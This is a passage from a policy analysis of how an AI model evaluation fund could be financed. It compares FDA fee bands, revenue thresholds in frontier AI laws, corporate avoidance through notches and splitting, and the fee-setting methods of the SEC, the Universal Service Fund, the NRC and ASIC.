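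The FDA still has to review changes to drugs it has already approved. In 2024 its main drug centre handled 257 supplements for new uses or similar changes, 1,047 for labelling and 2,463 for manufacturing, compared with 115 new applications. Most of these 3,767 supplements presumably take much less work than a new drug, but together they must still cost a fair amount to review. Companies pay for them largely through the annual program fee, so nobody has to decide whether a particular change warrants a separate charge.

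An AI fund could do the same with fixes to safeguards and other small updates, but it would have to watch for developers that split a large upgrade into many small ones. If each of ten updates raised a model's score by a tenth of the amount that triggers a fee, the developer would pay nothing, even though the total improvement was large enough to trigger one. To prevent this, the fund should compare each version with the last one that an evaluator fully assessed, rather than with the version just before it.

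### Fees by workload

In their November 2026 paper, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the fund sort assessments into workload bands in advance, considering the model family, material changes, the access an evaluator needs and the assessment's complexity. They also want developers to pay upfront.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding applies only to the version an evaluator tested, and that an updated version needs a new review. This makes bands necessary, because a single price for every review would be extremely expensive for a developer that updates its models every week. With bands, most reviews could be short and cheap. The fund could also charge less for the second model in a family, because the evaluator would already know how to run it.

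The paper sets no fees for the bands, but the FDA charges graded fees for medical devices. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists them. The AI equivalents in the last column are only suggestions.

| Medical device submission | 2027 fee | Share of full fee | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full application | $636,732 | 100% | New model |
| Supplement for a major change that needs clinical data | $509,386 | 80% | Retraining that adds important skills |
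| Supplement for a significant change that needs little or no clinical data | $95,510 | 15% | Access to a new tool |
| Notice of a change in manufacturing | $10,188 | 1.6% | Small update |

Suppose a full assessment costs $1 million. In one year, a developer releases a new model, retrains it twice, gives it three new tools and makes 20 small updates. On this scale it would owe $1 million for the model, $1.6 million for the retraining, $450,000 for the tools and $320,000 for the updates, or about $3.4 million. A flat fee of $1 million for every change would cost it $26 million. If only new models carried a fee, it would owe $1 million and the annual charge would have to cover the rest.

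These percentages suit medical devices and could be badly wrong for AI. Giving a model control of a computer might require more testing than retraining it would. The fund would have to begin with rough fee bands, record the hours and tokens that evaluators used, and revise the fees after a year or two, much as the FDA uses records of staff time to forecast its workload.

Bands also give developers a reason to dispute how their models are classified. On the device scale, a developer would save $650,000 by persuading the fund that a retrained model belongs in the 15% band instead of the 80% band. The fund should therefore choose the band, publish its reasons and allow a quick appeal before testing begins. It should not raise the evaluator's pay if the results are bad. Kalkar and colleagues warn against paying evaluators more for finding more failures, and an evaluator that could move a model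 into a higher band by finding a problem would have the same incentive to find failures.

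## How do companies respond to size thresholds and flat charges?

Companies near a size threshold often limit their growth or restructure to stay below it, especially if crossing it triggers a flat charge. The largest AI developers are too far above the thresholds in current laws for this to be worthwhile. A levy is more vulnerable to avoidance by mid-sized developers and through deals in which one company trains a model and another earns the money from it.

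### Why levies have thresholds

Collecting the levy from a small company can cost more than it brings in. Suppose the fund spends $50,000 checking each return. At 0.057% of revenue, the rate that would raise $60 million from Anthropic and OpenAI, a company would need about $88 million in revenue for its payment to cover that cost. The company also has to pay someone to prepare the return.

Legislators also want to protect small firms. When Florida congressman Scott Franklin announced his support for the FRONTIER Act, his office said the bill would let startups compete without unnecessary federal regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a high threshold also reduces the pressure towards market concentration and lets regulators, who have few technical experts, focus on the companies at the frontier.

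### What a flat charge does at the threshold

A threshold is called a notch when crossing it triggers the whole charge at once. Suppose a company owes nothing on revenue up to $500 million and a flat $40 million above that, and makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales before the charge. At exactly $500 million, it earns $100 million. If it sells slightly more, its profit drops to about $60 million, and it doesn't get back to $100 million until revenue reaches $700 million. Anywhere between those two revenue levels, the company would earn more by keeping its revenue at $500 million.

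The table compares this with a 5% charge on only the revenue above $500 million. A company with revenue of $1.3 billion would pay $40 million under either.

| Revenue | Profit before the charge | Profit after a flat $40 million | Profit after 5% of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $501 million | $100.2 million | $60.2 million | $100.15 million |
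| $600 million | $120 million | $80 million | $115 million |
| $700 million | $140 million | $100 million | $130 million |
| $1.3 billion | $260 million | $220 million | $220 million |

With a charge on the excess, growth always pays, because the company keeps 15 cents of every extra dollar. With a flat charge, the range in which growth doesn't pay has a simple width:

width = charge ÷ profit on each extra dollar of revenue = $40 million ÷ 0.20 = $200 million

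At a margin of 10%, the range would be $400 million wide. The relevant margin is the profit on extra sales, so a developer that loses money overall because of its research costs can still have a narrow range if each additional sale is very profitable.

Exempting the first $500 million of each developer's revenue would cost an AI fund almost nothing, because the main payers are so large. Anthropic and OpenAI have combined annualised revenue of about $105 billion, $104 billion of which would still be levied. The rate needed to raise $60 million would rise from 0.0571% to 0.0577%. A developer with revenue of $510 million would pay only on the $10 million above the threshold and would owe about $5,800.

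Assessing that developer's model might still cost $1 million. If the developer has to pay for the assessment as soon as it crosses the threshold, this creates a notch again, but at a 20% margin the notch is only $5 million wide. Capping the total charge at 0.1% of revenue would halve the notch's width.

### Evidence from taxpayers and banks

Pakistan's income tax had many notches in the late 2000s. People who moved into a higher bracket paid the higher rate on all their income, whereas most countries charge it only on the income above the threshold. For example, the rate for self-employed people rose from 7.5% to 10% at 400,000 rupees, so someone who earned 400,000 kept 370,000, while someone who earned 405,000 kept only 364,500.

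Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, used tax records to compare the number of people at each income with the number expected without a notch. They estimated the latter by fitting a smooth curve to incomes further away. They found sharp bunching just below the notches and fewer people than expected just above. Yet many taxpayers stayed in ranges where a slightly lower income would have left them with more money. Kleven and Waseem estimate that about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of self-employed people in those ranges did not respond, perhaps because they didn't know the rules or couldn't easily adjust their income. Without such obstacles, the bunching would have been much larger.

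Companies can also stay small on paper by splitting up. When Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax in 1989, it let companies with sales of up to ¥500 million use a simplified calculation. Most of them could treat 20% of their sales as value added, even if the true figure was higher. A company with sales of ¥900 million and true value added of 40% would have owed ¥10.8 million. If it had split into two companies with sales of ¥450 million each, they would have owed ¥5.4 million in total. *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds* (Onji, 2009) compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after the tax began and found a new cluster just below ¥500 million, as one would expect if larger firms were incorporating parts of their business separately.

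American banks are a closer comparison, since they are large and closely regulated. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on banks with assets above $10 billion and still more on those above $50 billion. One of the rules that applied above $10 billion limited the fee a bank could collect on each debit card payment, which cut the average fee from about 44 cents to roughly 24 cents. A bank that handled 100 million debit payments a year would therefore lose about $20 million annually by crossing the $10 billion threshold.

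Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds*, compared banks near the two thresholds with other banks, before and after the law, and found that banks just below the thresholds grew more slowly afterwards. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), Alvero, Ando and Xiao estimated the cost of the rules from how much banks bunched below the thresholds, reasoning that banks would hold back more if crossing cost them more. The estimated costs were substantial but well below what banks claimed. Legislators should therefore be sceptical when companies near an AI threshold say that crossing it would ruin them.

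In 2015, New York Community Bancorp agreed to buy another bank, which would have taken its assets far past the $50 billion threshold, but the deal collapsed a year later. The bank then waited below the threshold, with about $49 billion in assets at the end of both 2016 and 2017. Congress raised the threshold in 2018, and by the end of that year the bank had nearly $52 billion.

### What carries over to AI developers

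AI developers would also have an incentive to stay below a threshold, but a regulator couldn't detect this by looking for bunching. Bunching was visible in these studies because they covered many taxpayers, companies or banks. With perhaps five main payers, an AI regulator would have to investigate each suspicious case individually. The obstacles that kept most Pakistani taxpayers from responding would also matter less, because AI developers employ lawyers and accountants to find such savings.

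AI developers differ from banks mainly in how fast they grow. A bank can stay just below a size threshold for years, but Anthropic's revenue rose almost twelvefold in 2025. At that pace, a company's revenue grows from $500 million to $700 million in about seven weeks. Limiting sales to stay below a threshold would also cost a developer far more than it saved. If investors value a developer at 20 times its revenue, giving up $50 million of sales to avoid a $40 million charge lowers its value by $1 billion.

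Bunching is more likely among developers that grow slowly or depend on a few large contracts they can easily postpone. Splitting is a more serious risk than slow growth, because a company can split on paper without losing any customers.

### The thresholds in AI law

Gluck notes that New York and California use the same revenue threshold to define a "large frontier developer", while the FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending. All three also require a company to have trained a model above the compute threshold.

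| Law | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over $500 million | No test | One year |
| New York RAISE Act | Over $500 million | No test | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Previous 36 months |

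The federal amounts are three-year totals, so the annual averages are a third as large. The bottom tier requires average revenue of only about $17 million a year but average spending of $333 million. The top tier requires averages of about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion.

Each tier also brings duties that cost money, and companies will weigh these together with any levy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office explains that every tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it. A company entering the top tier would still need its annual compliance audit and would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment. This added expense would create a notch at the top-tier threshold even if the levy itself rose smoothly.

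The federal figures come from the July 2026 text, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a summary of a revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined the revised bill.

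The bill's July version would have stopped states from imposing their own frontier safety duties, and Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill doesn't override stronger state laws. A growing developer could then cross a federal threshold, the states' $500 million threshold and a second federal threshold, each with its own definitions and paperwork.

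### Where current developers stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are far above every revenue threshold in the table, and both have almost certainly passed the spending tests. Google and Meta pass the revenue tests on advertising alone, and SpaceXAI passes them on SpaceX's revenue. Microsoft and Amazon also pass the revenue tests, so their status depends on whether they have trained a model above the compute threshold.

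It is harder to tell whether smaller developers exceed the thresholds. Mistral's annualised revenue was below $1 billion in late 2025, so it could be above or below the state threshold. At their recent rates of spending on research computing, MiniMax and Z.ai would each spend less than $1 billion over three years, although salaries and growth could push their totals above that amount.

The table applies these tests to Anthropic's revenue in earlier years, as if the laws had already been in force, and shows how late the tests can be.

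| Date | Revenue in the previous calendar year | Over New York's $500 million? | Revenue in the previous 36 months | Over the federal $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2025 | $386 million | No | Under $500 million | No |
| January 1, 2026 | $4.585 billion | Yes | $5.012 billion | Yes, by $12 million |
| January 1, 2027 | Over $33 billion | Yes | Over $38 billion | Yes |

New York's test would have exempted Anthropic throughout 2025, when it released five main models. Under the federal test, Anthropic would have released all five before reaching the top tier. It might have reached that tier even later, because it would also have needed $10 billion of development spending. OpenAI, whose 2024 revenue was $3.7 billion, would have paid New York's charge all year.

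A forward-looking test would catch such companies sooner. The sample wording in Ball and Ramakrishnan covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Developers have to plan large training runs well in advance, so they usually know early in the year whether they will reach that amount.

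### How the laws block splitting and timing

Companies could benefit from splitting under Japan's threshold because it applied to each corporation separately. The American AI laws instead combine the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. If a developer with revenue of $900 million splits into two subsidiaries with $450 million each, its revenue under New York's law is still $900 million. The New York State Senate text defines an affiliate as anyone who "directly or indirectly" controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. The FRONTIER Act's definition is weaker because it may not cover direct control.

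New York also collects information that would help an inspector find hidden links. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. It has to file again every two years and whenever somebody transfers ownership of a frontier model, so moving a model to a new company would leave a record.

A calendar-year test gives companies some room to stay under the threshold by delaying revenue. A developer heading for revenue of $503 million could put off a $4 million licensing deal from December to January and stay exempt for another year. Accounting rules limit this, since companies must generally record revenue when they deliver a service, but they can easily delay the start of a new contract. Delaying a deal is much less useful under the U.S. House of Representatives text, which applies the test to the previous 36 months and repeats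 it on the first day of every month. Putting off a deal by a month would therefore extend the company's exemption by a month at most.

The three-year window may also keep a developer above the threshold for two years after a very good year, even if it has since lost its customers and can least afford a flat charge. The fund could solve this by using the three-year window to decide who is covered and the latest year's figures to calculate what they owe.

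Ball's draft statute measures size by users in a similar way. Its threshold is an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States over 12 months, added up across similar products and affiliates. A company couldn't get under it by splitting one chatbot into two apps or by having fewer users in December. But the draft counts people who start a session or call the developer's system themselves, so it might miss people who use the model through another company's product.

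### The gaps that remain

Affiliate rules depend on control, but neither New York's law nor the federal July bill defines "control". Suppose two technology groups each own half of a joint venture that trains a frontier model, spends $3 billion and sells nothing. If neither group controls the venture, their revenue doesn't count toward its total, and it falls below every revenue threshold. New York could argue that the venture and its owners are one "person", because its law defines that term to include joint ventures and groups "acting in concert". The federal bill refers only to an "entity" and has no such language.

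American banking law presumes control when one company holds 25% of any class of another's voting shares. A levy could use the same figure to decide which companies to group together when applying the size threshold, but it needs a narrower definition of the group to calculate the charge. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. If the levy treated the two as one company and charged them on revenue, the charge would also apply to Microsoft's income from Windows and Xbox.

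A developer could also move its training into a separate company. The laws reduce the benefit of doing so because they define a frontier developer as one that "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that has already trained one remains a frontier developer even if somebody else trains its next model. The definition doesn't cover a company that has never trained one. If an independent laboratory licensed its model to a software company for $400 million a year, and the software company earned $5 billion from it, neither would pay in New York, because the laboratory is too small to be charged and the software company isn't a frontier developer.

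Companies often have good commercial reasons for such deals. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid it about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models, without buying the company. A regulator could hardly call that a sham. A simpler rule would treat both the company that carried out a training run and whoever paid for most of it as its developers. The software company in the example above would then be covered if its licence payments had financed the training.

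The FRONTIER Act leaves another gap because it covers only developers that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If such a company spent all of it on training frontier models, it would remain outside both tiers because it had no revenue. A developer that can spend $1 billion can also afford a levy, so the revenue test protects few companies that need protection. Dropping the revenue test would be better than covering developers that meet either test, which would include any developer with sales above $50 million over three years, however little it spent.

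The spending test can miss frontier developers too. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $70 million to $140 million, depending on the peak speed assumed for the chip. An efficient developer could complete several such runs in three years and still spend less than $1 billion.

### Thresholds that officials can only raise

Under the July text, a Commerce Department official could raise the revenue, spending and compute thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

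Letting the official raise thresholds but not lower them fits badly with the bill's criteria. The U.S. House of Representatives text tells the official to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and cheaper training or better algorithms could make a lower threshold necessary. The rule also gives developers just above a threshold a reason to lobby the official for an increase, while nobody can ask for a reduction.

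There is a reasonable case for the restriction, because an agency funded by fees might lower its threshold to find more payers, and startups would have to plan for a threshold that could fall to their size. Limiting the threshold to a set range would address both concerns. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how Congress can put a basic definition in the statute and let an agency issue and update a more detailed one. Congress could, for example, set the spending threshold at $1 billion and let the official move it between $500 million and $2 billion.

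Even with well-drafted rules, an office without accountants would struggle to review joint ventures and licensing deals. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill establishes the official's position only through a definition. It contrasts this with the earlier House draft, which authorised funding for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government scale.

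### Should the law cover companies or models?

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI rules to apply to large developers and everything they do, and to depend less on the properties of particular models. Most of their argument about regulation in general also applies to a levy.

Some argue that companies change more slowly than models. A legislature can track which companies spend billions on AI much more easily than it can track training methods, so a threshold based on company spending will need fewer revisions. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drugs are different, since a manufacturer can't usually make a medicine riskier after shipping it. This is one reason to be careful about copying the FDA's per-application fee.

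Some risks also have little to do with any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that lets a foreign government steal a powerful training method, and another that fails to screen new staff who later sabotage its safety systems. Two models that are safe separately may also be dangerous together, for instance if one is a highly capable agent and the other contains the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Evaluators have to examine the whole company to look for these problems, so it makes sense to recover the cost of that work from the company.

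Covering companies rather than models also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. Rules can require a developer to report regularly on everything it is training, storing or selling, however it names its models. The annual part of a two-part fee could work the same way, but the per-assessment part would still need a definition of a release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against using dangerous capabilities as the trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. A company would have the same reason if it owed a levy only after somebody found that its model could help with a cyberattack.

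Companies might divide themselves to stay below a size threshold. The paper argues that courts and regulators can already deal with this, for example by ignoring the legal separation between a parent and a sham subsidiary, or by treating companies under common control as one. It adds that there are so few frontier developers that bad-faith attempts would be easy to spot. This is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for joint ventures and licences between independent companies, because the rules against shams don't cover a genuine deal that happens to reduce a levy.

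A more serious objection is that dangerous models may come from small companies. If many developers well behind the frontier could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a rule that covered only the largest developers would miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer. They argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own, because the most advanced models would pose risks that others didn't.

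This problem is easier to solve for a levy, because a company can be exempt from paying and still have its models tested. Suppose the fund has a budget of $60 million and small developers release three worrying models in a year. If each assessment costs $1 million, testing all three adds 5% to the budget, which the large developers could pay through the annual charge.

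## How do fee-funded regulators keep income in step with cost?

Fee-funded regulators usually recalculate their rates at least once a year from an approved budget and a forecast of the fee base. This brings in roughly the right total, but rates can swing widely, and the remaining payers have to cover whatever others avoid. An AI evaluation fund could use the same method, but it might also depend on one company for more than half of its income.

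### The rate formula

Most of these calculations are versions of one formula:

next year's rate = (approved budget + past shortfall − past surplus + change in reserve) ÷ forecast base

Suppose an AI fund needs to raise $65 million: $60 million for its budget, $3 million to cover last year's shortfall and $2 million for its reserve. It forecasts developers' revenue of $100 billion, so it sets a rate of 0.065%. If revenue is only $90 billion, the fund collects $58.5 million and adds the missing $6.5 million to the next year's target. If revenue is $130 billion, it collects $84.5 million and the surplus lowers the next year's rate.

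A fund that carries a shortfall forward must still pay this month's salaries, so it also needs a reserve. The right size for the reserve depends partly on when the fund sends its bills.

| | Charging in advance on forecasts | Billing afterwards on actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| When the money arrives | Before or during the work | After the year ends |
| What payers know beforehand | The rate | An estimate |
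| If the base is smaller than expected | The fund runs short until a later rate makes up the difference | The total is unaffected, but each payer owes more per unit |
| If costs are higher than expected | The fund uses its reserve or does less work | Payers get a larger bill for a year that is already over |

Billing companies after the year's costs are known is more accurate than billing in advance, but somebody has to lend the regulator a year's budget, and a company may have closed by the time its invoice arrives. Many regulators therefore send provisional bills and correct them later, as New York does with virtual currency firms.

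An AI fund could avoid forecasting the levy base. A regulator that charges on millions of transactions needs to announce a rate, but a fund with five payers can bill each one a fixed dollar amount. It could split its $60 million budget among the developers in proportion to their recent revenue and collect the money in quarterly instalments.

### A fee that fell to zero and came back

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recovers its budget through a small fee on sales of shares and options, under Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act. Stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, pay the fee and recoup it from brokers, who usually pass it on to investors.

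Until 2002 Congress fixed the rate in law. Trading grew so much in the 1990s that the fee raised far more than the SEC cost, as the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Reforming the Section 31 Fee Framework* (2025) explains. A fixed charge on training compute would go wrong in the same way, only faster. Congress responded by telling the SEC to reset the rate every year:

rate = (this year's budget − fees already collected this year) ÷ forecast sales for the rest of the year

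The forecast uses about ten years of monthly data. The SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2026) predicts an eight-month average of daily sales from the two averages before it:

this month's average = $686 million + 1.647 × last month's average − 0.645 × the average of the month before

Even with so much data, forecasts can be far off. In April 2025, the SEC expected sales of about $761 billion a day through August. Sales actually averaged about $941 billion a day from April to November, 24% more than forecast. An AI fund would start with only a few years of data from a handful of companies.

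Late budgets have caused the SEC more trouble than poor forecasts. It can't change its fee rate until 60 days after Congress passes a full-year budget, and the old rate applies until then, whether or not it suits the current budget. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, Congress has passed a full-year budget before the start of the fiscal year only four times in four decades.

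| Period | Fee per $1 million of sales |
|---|---|
| Until May 21, 2024 | $8.00 |
| May 22, 2024 to May 13, 2025 | $27.80 |
| May 14, 2025 to April 3, 2026 | $0 |
| From April 4, 2026 | $20.60 |

By May 2025, the SEC expected to have collected $3.52 billion against a budget of $2.19 billion. The formula then gave a rate of minus $23.40, according to the SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2025). Because the law doesn't provide for a negative fee, the SEC set the rate at zero. The next budget was late too, so the zero rate lasted almost 11 months. The SEC then had to collect the full year's $2.15 billion in the five months to the end of August.

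A constant rate would have been much lower than either peak. Dividing each year's budget by the SEC's figures for that year's total sales gives about $11.90 per million dollars for fiscal 2025 and $8.40 for fiscal 2026.

The SEC's formula also doesn't adjust for past surpluses. The SEC set its 2026 rate to collect the full budget, without crediting the extra $1.3 billion it expected to collect the year before. It could overcollect again, because the SEC (2026) announced that the $20.60 rate will stay in force until 60 days after Congress passes the 2027 budget. At the sales forecast for 2026, that rate would raise another $2.15 billion in about 103 trading days, which is before the end of January if counted from September 1.

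These swings don't change what the SEC can spend, since Congress decides that separately, but they affect investors. IEX's *The Section 31 Fee Rollercoaster* (2026) found that the gap between buying and selling prices for three large exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares, narrowed when the fee fell to zero and widened when it returned. Trading in such funds also fell relative to single stocks after the April increase. IEX runs a stock exchange and has an interest in the result, and other events may have moved the market in those weeks. But the gap changed in the expected direction both times, which makes the fee a plausible cause.

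Both IEX and the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation would have the SEC set a fee rate at the start of every fiscal year and adjust it once Congress passes the budget. The committee would also allow quarterly changes. Current law already provides for a mid-year reset if forecast sales move by at least 10%, but IEX says late budgets usually prevent the reset.

### A charge on a shrinking base

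The Universal Service Fund subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, low-income households, schools and healthcare centres. Telecoms companies pay it a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) resets this percentage, called the contribution factor, every quarter:

factor = amount to collect ÷ (0.99 × (revenue − amount to collect))

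The FCC subtracts the amount to collect because companies pass the charge on to customers and report it as revenue. Without the subtraction, they would pay a charge on the charge. Multiplying by 0.99 allows for the 1% of contributions that the fund doesn't expect to receive.

The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) shows the full calculation. Programmes needed $2,086 million and administration $66 million. The FCC subtracted $149 million to correct for earlier periods, which left $2,003 million to collect from companies with $7.22 billion of revenue. That gave a factor of 38.8%. Officials had already reduced the programme figure by $125 million using unspent money from earlier years. Without that money, the factor would have been about 42%.

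The next table compares recent quarters with late 2021. The figures come from the FCC, the Benton Institute's *Proposed Fourth Quarter 2021 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2021) and the *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026) from USAC, the nonprofit company that administers the fund. Amounts marked "about" are calculated from the factor and the revenue.

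| Quarter | Chargeable revenue | Amount to collect | Contribution factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | $9.52 billion | About $2.13 billion | 29.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.22 billion | $2.00 billion | 38.8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | $6.91 billion | About $2.03 billion | 42.0% |

The Universal Service Fund (USF) needed slightly less money in late 2026 than five years earlier, yet its contribution factor rose by almost 13 percentage points. The shrinking revenue base therefore accounts for the whole increase. The factor will reach 48.3% in the first quarter of 2027, its third record in a row (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*).

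*Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) notes that the fund still charges voice revenue, although it now focuses much more on supporting broadband. A rising factor also gives companies a reason to earn money from services that don't carry the charge, and customers a reason to drop the ones that do. We can't tell from these figures how much of the decline the charge caused, since people had many other reasons to make fewer phone calls.

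The same could happen to an AI levy on pretraining compute if developers kept moving work into reinforcement learning and inference. The fund would still collect its budget every year, so no shortfall would force a legislature to reconsider the levy's base.

The fund's way of correcting forecasts is worth copying because a company can't gain on average by guessing low and paying later. Companies forecast their revenue each quarter and report the actual figure the following April. A company that forecast too much gets a refund on the excess at the average of the year's two lowest factors, while one that forecast too little pays on the shortfall at the average of the two highest. With 2026's factors, and ignoring the correction for passed-on charges, a company that forecast $10 million too much would get back $3.73 million, and one that forecast $10 million too little would owe $4.04 million.

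When a company doesn't file a forecast, USAC estimates its revenue from earlier filings. It did this for 199 companies in the fourth quarter of 2026, while 3,191 others filed. An AI fund would need the same power, because if one of five companies didn't file, the fund could be unable to calculate any company's share.

### Hourly bills and an annual fee for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already uses a two-part fee. It bills companies by the hour for specific work, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant, and recovers most of its remaining costs through annual fees. For power reactors, the calculation is roughly:

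annual fee per reactor = (cost of regulating reactors − hourly fees from reactors) ÷ number of reactors

Reactor closures can raise the annual fee for the remaining reactors because fewer reactors share the cost and the NRC loses most of the hourly fees from those that closed. Suppose, with invented figures, that regulating 100 reactors costs $600 million a year and hourly fees bring in $150 million. The annual fee is then $4.5 million per reactor. If ten reactors close and the NRC's costs and hourly income stay the same, the fee rises to $5 million. If hourly income also falls by $15 million before the NRC can reduce its staff, the fee rises to about $5.17 million.

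The number of operating reactors in the United States fell from 104 in 2012 to 92 in 2022. That alone would have raised each reactor's share of a fixed cost by 13%. But the fee per reactor fell from about $4.8 million in fiscal 2015 to $4.3 million in 2017, as the agency cut its budget, before reaching $5.5 million in 2023. The regulator's spending can evidently affect the fee more than the number of payers does, at least when payers leave a few at a time.

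Companies that still ran reactors objected to funding the NRC at staffing levels set for a larger industry. In the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, Congress limited the annual fee per reactor to its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. The NRC can waive the limit for a year if it tells Congress that the limit might compromise safety. The Act also requires the agency, as far as practicable, to keep corporate overheads below a set share of its budget. That share started at 30% in 2021 and fell to 28% in 2025.

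Once a limit on the fee takes effect, the agency must spend less or somebody else must pay the difference, because the limit doesn't itself lower the cost of regulation. The limit on overheads applies to the cost itself, and an AI law could include one without restricting the number of tests.

In 2024 Congress cut the hourly rate that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges companies applying to build advanced reactors. The NRC's 2025 fee rule set their rate at $148, compared with $318 for other work, by leaving out most overheads. Congress excluded those overheads from the costs the NRC has to recover, so taxpayers fund the discount. If an AI law gives small developers a lower price for assessments, it should also provide public money to fund the discount, or at least specify which companies will cover it.

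### Australia's bills after the event

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, sends its bills after the financial year ends. It publishes an estimate first. Later it adds up what it spent on each type of business and divides that amount among the businesses concerned. A firm that gives personal financial advice to ordinary clients pays:

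levy = A$1,500 + (number of its advisers × charge per adviser)

The charge per adviser is the cost left after the A$1,500 payments, divided by the number of advisers in the industry. It was A$934 in 2017–18, the first year, and A$2,426 in 2019–20. ASIC's estimate for 2020–21 was A$3,138, more than three times the first charge.

Advisers were leaving the industry while ASIC was spending more on enforcement after a royal commission (a public inquiry) exposed misconduct in banking and financial advice. Their number fell from about 28,000 at the end of 2018 to fewer than 20,000 by mid-2021. That fall alone would have raised the charge by roughly two-fifths, so most of the increase came from ASIC's spending. Several large banks, whose past advice had led to much of the enforcement work, had sold or closed their advice businesses. Small firms that stayed complained that they were paying for other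 companies' misconduct.

In August 2021 the Australian government cut the charge to its 2018–19 level of A$1,142 for two years, and taxpayers covered the difference. When the freeze ended, the charge rose to A$2,818 for 2022–23, an increase of almost 150%. The Treasury reviewed the system and reported in 2023 that the basic model was still appropriate. It recommended no large changes to how ASIC divides its costs.

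The freeze gave advisers temporary relief, followed by a sudden increase in the charge. Small firms could have planned more easily for gradual increases, but taxpayers would have had to contribute for longer. An AI fund can also avoid complaints about paying for other companies' misconduct by billing a developer directly for any investigation that concerns only that developer. Otherwise, if five companies split shared costs equally, the four with no part in the Hugging Face attack would pay 80% of the cost of investigating it.

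### Who pays for avoidance and waste?

When some payers avoid a levy, automatic adjustment, like apportionment, protects the regulator's income by charging the other payers more. The fund's staff therefore have little financial reason to pursue those who avoid it, even if the remaining payers have one.

One safeguard is to publish the budget, the base and the rate together every year, and to require a review of the base if the rate rises much faster than the budget. A 20% trigger would have forced a review of the Universal Service Fund well before its factor reached 48.3%. That test wouldn't be enough for AI, because the base is growing quickly. If total compute grew fivefold and half of it escaped the levy, the counted base would still be two and a half times larger and the rate would fall. The fund should also compare growth in the base with outside estimates of developers' compute use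 or spending.

Automatic adjustment can weaken cost discipline too, because a regulator that can pass on all its costs doesn't lose money when a project overruns. A regulator on a fixed rate has to keep its spending within its income.

Brokers pay part of the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades that American regulators use to investigate the markets, but they don't control its budget. Their trade association, SIFMA (2025), complained of "ever-increasing CAT costs, lacking any transparency or accountability" when it welcomed an SEC order to reduce them. SIFMA is not neutral, because its members save money when the database costs less. But the order allowed changes designed to save millions of dollars a year, which suggests that some costs could be cut.

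Frontier developers that complain about the cost of testing could really be objecting to its thoroughness. Someone other than the evaluator and the developers paying the levy should therefore approve the budget, as Congress does for the SEC. Control over the Universal Service Fund is looser, because the spending projections made by its administrator, USAC, and the resulting contribution factor take effect automatically unless the FCC acts within 14 days of the notice.

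For an AI fund, the legislature could approve a budget for two or three years and let an independent board adjust it within set limits. The board could compare the hours and tokens used in similar assessments and ask why one cost much more than another.

### Limits, resets and surpluses

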